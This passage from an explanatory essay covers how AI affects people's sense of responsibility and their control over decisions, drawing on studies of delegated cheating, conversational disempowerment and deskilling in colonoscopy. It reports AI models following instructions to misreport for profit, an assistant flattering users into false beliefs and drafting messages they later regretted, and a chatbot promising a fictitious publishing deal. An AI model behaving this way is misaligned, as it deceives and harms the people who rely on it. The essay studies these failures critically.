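In a second experiment, participants could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, whichever form the instructions took, and the pattern of honesty among them was almost the same as in the first experiment. People therefore didn't choose the machine more often when a dial made cheating easier, but they cheated more once they had the dial.

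Köbis and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability. To make the rule-following machine cheat, a person has to write down the lie, for example that it should report a 6 when the die shows a 1. With the dial, the person only has to choose profit and the machine produces the false reports, so people can avoid seeing themselves as liars. This is the most natural explanation, but the experiments don't establish it. The researchers asked participants about their moral emotions in every study and found no clear pattern. Another possibility is that a dial with profit at one end suggests that wanting profit is acceptable. The researchers tried different labels and got the same result, but the new labels also put profit at one end.

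The vagueness of the instructions seems to have mattered more than the machine. When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those writing to a person and those writing to an AI model. In a similar game about declaring income for tax, people asked an AI model to declare 83% of their income and a person to declare 85%. That gap is small, though it would add up across a country's tax returns.

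People and machines differed much more in how they responded. In the die game, human agents carried out 42% of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, although refusing cost them money. GPT-4, an AI model that OpenAI has since replaced, carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. Three other models also mostly complied. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions was the most effective remedy, but the researchers doubt that this is practical because someone would have to write a new ban for every task.

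An organisation that replaces staff with a machine may lose a check it did not know it had. Before Robodebt, an officer who thought a debt was false could decline to raise it. Such an officer may feel uneasy about an order even if the manager who gave it does not.

The dial also resembles the way officials direct a reinforcement-learning system through its reward function. A manager who had to write "stop the payment of anyone who doesn't reply within a week, including people in hospital" would have to think about what she was asking for. If she only sets a goal of reducing overpayments, she can avoid thinking about that, even though the system may arrive at much the same rule. When an office tests a policy on old records, it could have someone describe in plain words what the policy would have done to claimants, and require the manager to sign that description. She could still approve the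 policy, but it would be harder for her to claim she had asked for something else.

### Passing on a moral choice

In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman tested whether people use AI to make a moral choice feel less burdensome. They gave each participant $10 to divide with a stranger. Participants could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by giving the stranger a code needed for the payment. About 35% chose this option, even though it made the experiment much longer for them, and they gave away significantly less than the other participants.

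People with more generous attitudes in general, who would normally have given more, involved ChatGPT more often. So did people who attributed more of the responsibility for the transfer to the AI. Tontrup and Sprigman conclude that involving ChatGPT relieved generous people of some of the discomfort of being selfish. They also ran a version with an ordinary computer program in place of ChatGPT, to separate the effect of an agent that seems responsible from the effect of putting any software between the two people.

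In the other experiment, nobody could gain money by delegating. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) offered participants a choice between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A for seven children. The researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten. Participants could make the choice themselves or hand it over without learning the result. Some could hand it to an AI system and others to another participant.

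In a first study of 800 people, 17% delegated the decision to the AI and 7% to the other person. In a much larger study in Germany and the United States, 28% delegated to the AI and 18% to the other person. Surveys usually find that people dislike machines making moral decisions. These results suggest that they dislike it less when they would otherwise have to decide themselves. Delegation was more common among people who found the choice very difficult (41%) than among those who found it very easy (17%).

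People who delegated reported feeling less responsible, and the difference was larger when they had delegated to the AI. Delegating may have relieved them of responsibility, or people who felt less responsible to begin with may have been more willing to delegate. Hüholt and Szech got better evidence by telling some participants that the choice was hypothetical. Delegation to the AI was higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (30% versus 26%), but delegation to a person was lower (16% versus 21%). A real choice is a heavier burden, and people seem to have found it more acceptable to pass that burden to the AI than to another person.

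Participants who could delegate to the AI also seem to have persuaded themselves that it was better at such decisions. They rated its ability at 2.8 out of 5 when the donation was real and 2.6 when it was hypothetical, while participants who could delegate only to a person rated AI at 2.5 in both cases. Because assignment to the groups was random, participants' earlier opinions are unlikely to explain the difference. It is small, but it suggests a problem that a welfare office would find hard to detect. A caseworker may say she followed the fraud score because it is more accurate than she is. She may be right, or she may believe this because it lets her stop thinking about an eviction.

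### Whether a weaker feeling is a loss

Feeling less responsible is justified in some of these cases but not in others. A drone overseer with one button had little control, so she was right to feel less responsible. Making her feel fully responsible for a crash would only add self-blame to the blame that observers already tend to place on the nearest human. But in the $10 game, people could decide how much to give, so anyone who felt less responsible for a stingy gift because ChatGPT delivered it was mistaken.

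The donation experiment falls between the two. People who delegated didn't choose which children to help, so they could reasonably feel less responsible for that. But they chose to leave the decision to a system they knew almost nothing about, and they remained responsible for that choice, much as the driver with epilepsy was responsible for getting into his car.

Experiments suggest but do not prove that feeling less responsible makes people behave worse. People cheated or gave less when a machine gave them some distance from the act, but no experiment isolated the effect of the feeling itself. These experiments also involved temptations that caseworkers rarely face. A caseworker earns nothing by suspending an honest claimant, but she may be tempted to skip reading the file. None of the experiments tested whether reviewers who feel less responsible catch fewer errors. In the drone study,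 the group that felt least responsible made the best decisions, but only because its system had been right nine times in a row.

Some people would say that losing a sense of responsibility is bad for a person even if she makes good decisions and judges her own responsibility accurately. Spending every day approving things that would have happened anyway is unpleasant, and tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's answers without knowing whether their comments mattered described a similar experience. But if a caseworker feels that her approval is a formality because it is one, the job is at fault. If her office used training or extra buttons to make her feel more responsible, it would hide that fault from the person best placed to report it.

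Other things matter besides accuracy, though. People reasonably expect even Kiener's blameless lorry driver to feel terrible, and they would expect some of that feeling from a caseworker who had signed a wrongful suspension. They mainly want her to care about the claimant, which she can do without believing she was at fault.

A welfare office could check whether its reviewers' sense of responsibility matches their actual control. After a batch of files, it could ask them how far the decisions felt like their own, then compare their answers with their decisions on planted files. A reviewer who feels fully responsible but suspends the claimant whether or not the file contains the undertaker's invoice falsely reassures the office and herself. One who feels that her work changes nothing, although her overrides regularly save honest people's payments, may only need to be told the results of her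 overrides.

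## When people lose their say in decisions about their own lives

A caseworker who feels less responsible for suspending someone's benefits doesn't lose her own income if the suspension was wrong. But people also use machines in decisions about their own lives. A woman may ask a chatbot whether to leave her husband and follow its answer. A doctor may look less carefully for growths once an AI system finds them for her. A benefit claimant may lose her rent money because of a machine's score she never asked for. Each of them can lose a say in something important, and a good result doesn't always make up for that.

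### A forest and a chatbot

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) study people like the woman with the chatbot. They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are false, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. A conversation with an AI assistant disempowers a person to the extent that it moves them in any of these directions.

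In one example, someone has to decide whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead her to believe the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. Even if she has the facts right, it could pressure her, without her noticing, into the view that economic needs should come before the environment. Or she might know the facts and want to protect the forest, but be short of time and ask the assistant to write her public comment. If she submits a comment that doesn't express her position, she has acted against her values. An assistant that pressured a supporter of the development into opposing it would disempower him just as much.

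The example also shows how disempowerment differs from things that resemble it. If she asks the assistant which species live in the forest and believes a correct answer, she has deferred to it and lost nothing. If years of using a plant-recognition app have left her unable to identify an orchid herself, she has lost a skill, but she can still find out what grows there. Sharma and colleagues make the same point about people who can't navigate by the stars but have GPS. Disempowerment also differs from diminished agency, which is a reduced ability to pursue goals and influence the world. Someone pressured by an assistant into giving up her own view might run a brilliant campaign for the development. She would have plenty of agency but would be using it for values that weren't hers.

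Read literally, the definition covers anyone who is wrong about anything, including a man who misreads a bus timetable. It is also hard to apply to values, because people change them for good reasons as well as bad ones. If the assistant convinced her with a strong argument about local jobs, her new judgement may be as authentic as the old one. Sharma and colleagues think people must discover their values for themselves, but most people do that partly by arguing with others. One reasonable test is whether she would still accept her change of mind after seeing exactly how the assistant brought it about.

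These losses fall on individuals. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that humanity as a whole could also lose its influence over the economy and culture as AI replaces people in both. That could happen even if everyone understood their own situation and acted on their own values.

### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma and colleagues looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from about a week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations. A smaller model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

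A transcript rarely shows someone's deepest values or what she did afterwards, so the researchers mainly rated the *potential* for disempowerment. They rated it moderate when a user regularly asked the assistant to judge right and wrong, for example whether she was a good person, and severe when she systematically relied on it for moral judgements in place of her own.

| What the models found | Share of conversations |
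|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had actually acted against their values | 0.018% |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| The same, about health or about society and culture | about 5% each |
| The same, about software development | under 1% |

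Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential for distorted beliefs, and severe potential for distorted values or actions was rarer still. The rates for personal topics look much higher partly because they include moderate cases. Even so, if users had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

The assistant seldom invented things outright. More often, it emphatically agreed with what a user already believed, then agreed again when the user returned with a bigger claim. Some users came to believe that relatives or intelligence services were stalking them. In conversations about romance, the assistant wrote complete messages and added instructions, such as to wait three or four hours before sending them. Some people sent these messages and then wrote that they regretted it and that the words hadn't been theirs.

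*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) recounts an extreme case involving another chatbot. A security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts, wrote poems in his spare time. Over several months the chatbot praised them, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract, and told him where to meet an agent to sign it. No agent came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. In Sharma and colleagues' terms, his wish for readers was authentic and he acted on it, but he was disempowered because he held false beliefs about how to get readers.

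### Why the ratings are worrying

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025, because Anthropic doesn't keep ordinary conversations for long. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Personal topics became more common, but the share also rose within those topics.

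The rise began around the time Anthropic released new models but continued gradually for months. The researchers can't tell whether the models changed, users grew more willing to confide in them, or different people started leaving ratings. For example, if better models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer people will leave a thumbs down for broken code, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the remaining feedback.

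Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This matters because developers train assistants partly with a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer and uses those predictions to reward the assistant. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts, using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers. Its picks were disempowering about as often as answers chosen without it. Training with this preference model might therefore not make the problem worse, but it wouldn't fix it.

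Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, which also made the models that did the rating. The findings don't make the company look good, but outsiders can't check them against the conversations, which are private. The researchers compared the models' ratings with human ratings, and more than 95% were within one step of the human rating on a four-step scale. That is a loose standard, because "mild" counts as agreeing with "moderate". The study also covers only one product, and other assistants may behave differently and attract different users.

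The reported rates of actual harm are probably too low, because the models could count only what users mentioned in the same conversation. They also couldn't track users across conversations, which is how dependence on an assistant would develop.

### Deference that people welcome

The high ratings may mean people enjoy conversations that harm them. They may also mean many people want others to decide for them, which can be sensible. Sharma and colleagues accept both possibilities. They don't consider deference harmful in itself, since children rightly defer to their parents and some adults freely choose to let someone else take charge.

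Deference can be unsafe even when users welcome it. Users who had adopted a false belief also rated their conversations above average, presumably because they didn't know the belief was false. Users who had acted against their values gave ratings well below average. Approval is therefore least informative when users can't tell that something has gone wrong.

Regret is an imperfect guide too, because it can depend on the outcome. A woman who sends her former boyfriend an AI-written message may say it wasn't really her if he blocks her, but that it put her feelings perfectly if he comes back. People also regret messages they wrote themselves, and the study has no comparison group of people who wrote their own.

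Suppose a man lets an AI assistant choose his job, his flat and how he spends his evenings, and it always chooses in line with his values. Sharma and colleagues' definition implies that he isn't disempowered, because the definition concerns what happens to him and not whether he keeps the ability to decide. Many people would still feel that he had given something up.

Ji draws on the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions to explain this. Someone *opts* when she faces a choice that will change who she is and can't easily be undone, and she knows what life she is giving up. She *drifts* when she enters a new life through inertia or small steps, without ever facing the choice. A life someone drifts into may turn out happier than one she opted for, but the man with the assistant never faced any of the choices that shaped his life.

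Ji also gives a reason to doubt that the assistant could always choose in line with his values. Someone deciding whether to become a nurse doesn't yet know how much she will care about nursing after ten years. A model can estimate her chance of finishing the course, but it can't look up a value she hasn't formed. This argument is strong for a few large decisions but weak for everyday ones, such as where to have dinner.

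Deferring to an assistant can disempower people even when they welcome its help. They may be unable to tell that the assistant has misled them, or they may have needed to make the decision themselves to find out what they cared about. People can partly protect themselves by writing down their own view before they ask, as a reviewer can before seeing a score.

### A doctor when the machine is off

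A clinician may never have chosen to defer to an automated system; her employer installed it, and her judgement became less necessary. If she then gets worse at the task, her patients may suffer whenever the system is off or wrong.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for a loss of skill among 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, but used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months after the system arrived with examinations from the three months before.

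| Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|
| Before the AI system arrived | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Afterwards, with the system off | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |
| Afterwards, with the system on | 186 of 734 (25.3%) |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suggest that doctors who get used to the system become less motivated and less focused without it.

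The comparison has serious weaknesses. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take other patients. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients probably still differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study also didn't record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those centres had had an unusually good few months beforehand.

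Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced people were unlikely to change much over a few months, and so reject time alone as an explanation for the result. But by the same reasoning, the doctors are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. It is more plausible that they looked less carefully, which they could probably correct faster than a lost skill.

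Other evidence is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A journal editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, describes Okumura and colleagues' three-year study of more than 4,700 colonoscopies, which found no decline when the AI was off. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the system. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, another review, cites a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

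Whether a loss of skill harms patients overall also depends on how often doctors work without AI. Zhou cites a combined analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports gains in a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, and loss of skill lowers it by six when AI is off. Doctors would then find more adenomas overall if they used AI in more than 43% of examinations (6/14). But the gain may be smaller than eight points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated it, because the doctors working without AI might already have been used to having it.

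In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term *skill reallocation*. They argue that doctors who no longer have to search every frame can concentrate on getting a full view of the bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if the hospital lets doctors lose skills they still need when working without AI. They recommend regular practice with the system off and separate checks of doctors' performance with and without it. In a published reply to these and other critics, the Polish researchers said they meant their study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

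The advice would suit a welfare office. A caseworker who has seen a fraud score on every file for five years may no longer be able to judge a file without one, and her review is useful only if she can. The office could hide the score on a random tenth of files and check whether her decisions on those files get worse over time.

### When nobody earned the good result

Doctors who keep all their skills may still have fewer chances to use them. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue in *Automation, Work and the Achievement Gap* (2021) that automation creates *achievement gaps*, which mirror responsibility gaps. In an achievement gap, something good happens, but no worker did enough to deserve the credit. They consider achievement an important part of meaningful work.

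A doctor who spots a flat growth behind a fold of the bowel has achieved something. If the system draws a box around the growth and she removes it, the patient is just as well off, but she deserves less praise for finding it. This loss is different from feeling less in control in the moment, since she may feel fully in control of her instruments throughout.

One reply is that tools have always done part of the work, and nobody thinks less of an astronomer for using a telescope. People can also achieve as much in a different part of the job, as the doctor may if she now spends her effort on the growths that are hardest to classify or remove. But a caseworker who used to investigate claims and now approves four hundred suspensions a day has no difficult work to replace the investigations.

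The achievement gap is a weak reason to keep a person in a decision, because a doctor's pride in her work doesn't justify missing a patient's cancer. It is a better reason to design jobs carefully. The welfare office could let the system sort the files and have its caseworkers handle the phone calls and confusing cases, which they can still do well.

### The person whom the decision concerns

The concept of situational disempowerment leaves out whether the claimant can influence what happens to her. Sharma and colleagues hold that people can be empowered within almost any constraints, as long as they understand their situation and act on their own values. A claimant might know exactly why the office stopped her payment, think it unjust and say so. She would not be situationally disempowered, though she might have no influence over whether she keeps her flat.

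Ji complains that research on human oversight usually concentrates on the judge, doctor or caseworker who uses the system. Ji wants it to also examine whether the person affected can "understand, question, and reshape" the decision. A right to appeal helps people question a decision, but they may still be unable to understand or reshape it.

The Uber drivers who sued in Amsterdam, for example, were managed by algorithm. They couldn't see how Uber had decided to close their accounts, and they had to go to court to question the decision. Even if a driver gets his account back, that doesn't give him any influence over how Uber looks for fraud in the future. Their few cases don't show how most workers managed by algorithm fare, and workers with less time or support may never get to court.

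Winning a case may not change the rule. In Robodebt, the department kept averaging incomes after a tribunal had ruled against it.

Workers face the same difficulty when software scores their performance. Suppose a warehouse counts the parcels each worker handles in an hour. A worker may understand her score and get the company to correct it after a scanner fails, but still have no say in whether it should count the time she spends helping a new colleague. Somebody chose that measure, much as officials choose a reward function, and individual appeals rarely address that choice. Workers who could negotiate the measure together, for example through a union, would have more influence over their working lives than they would get from having their scores corrected.

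Ji identifies a similar limit in research on *recourse*, which aims to tell people what they would have to change to get a different result. An office might tell a claimant that she would have kept her benefit if she had completed a warehouse course. That helps if she wants to work in a warehouse, but not if she wants to argue that the office should have accepted a nursing course.

She may even appear to have made the choice herself. Suppose the office's system predicts her chance of finishing each course and shows her the three with the highest scores. Nursing isn't among them, because few people with her school record have finished it. She picks the warehouse course and signs a form saying it was her choice. Nobody has lied to her, and every prediction may be accurate, but she has drifted into warehouse work while her file records it as her choice. Ji calls this the *illusion of opting*.

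Human advisers also steer people, and Ji accepts that families, teachers and institutions always shape what someone hopes for. But Ji worries that an AI system can make one future look settled before a person has had time to test it or imagine another. Ji's argument is conceptual and includes no data, so it can't establish that a ranked list does this more than a hurried careers adviser does.

Ji thinks the danger is greatest for disadvantaged people, who have fewer trusted people to consult and would find it hardest to recover from a bad choice. That is plausible, but they may also have the most to gain. A claimant whose family knows no nurses might first learn about the nursing course from the system. The office could keep most of that benefit and avoid much of the danger by showing her every course she is allowed to take and explaining why the system ranked some of them low.

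When such advice turns out badly, Ji wants institutions to help people return to the paths they lost. The institutions would have to record the assumptions behind each recommendation and offer second chances. For this claimant, that could mean a funded place on the nursing course two years later, even if she has used up her training allowance in the warehouse.
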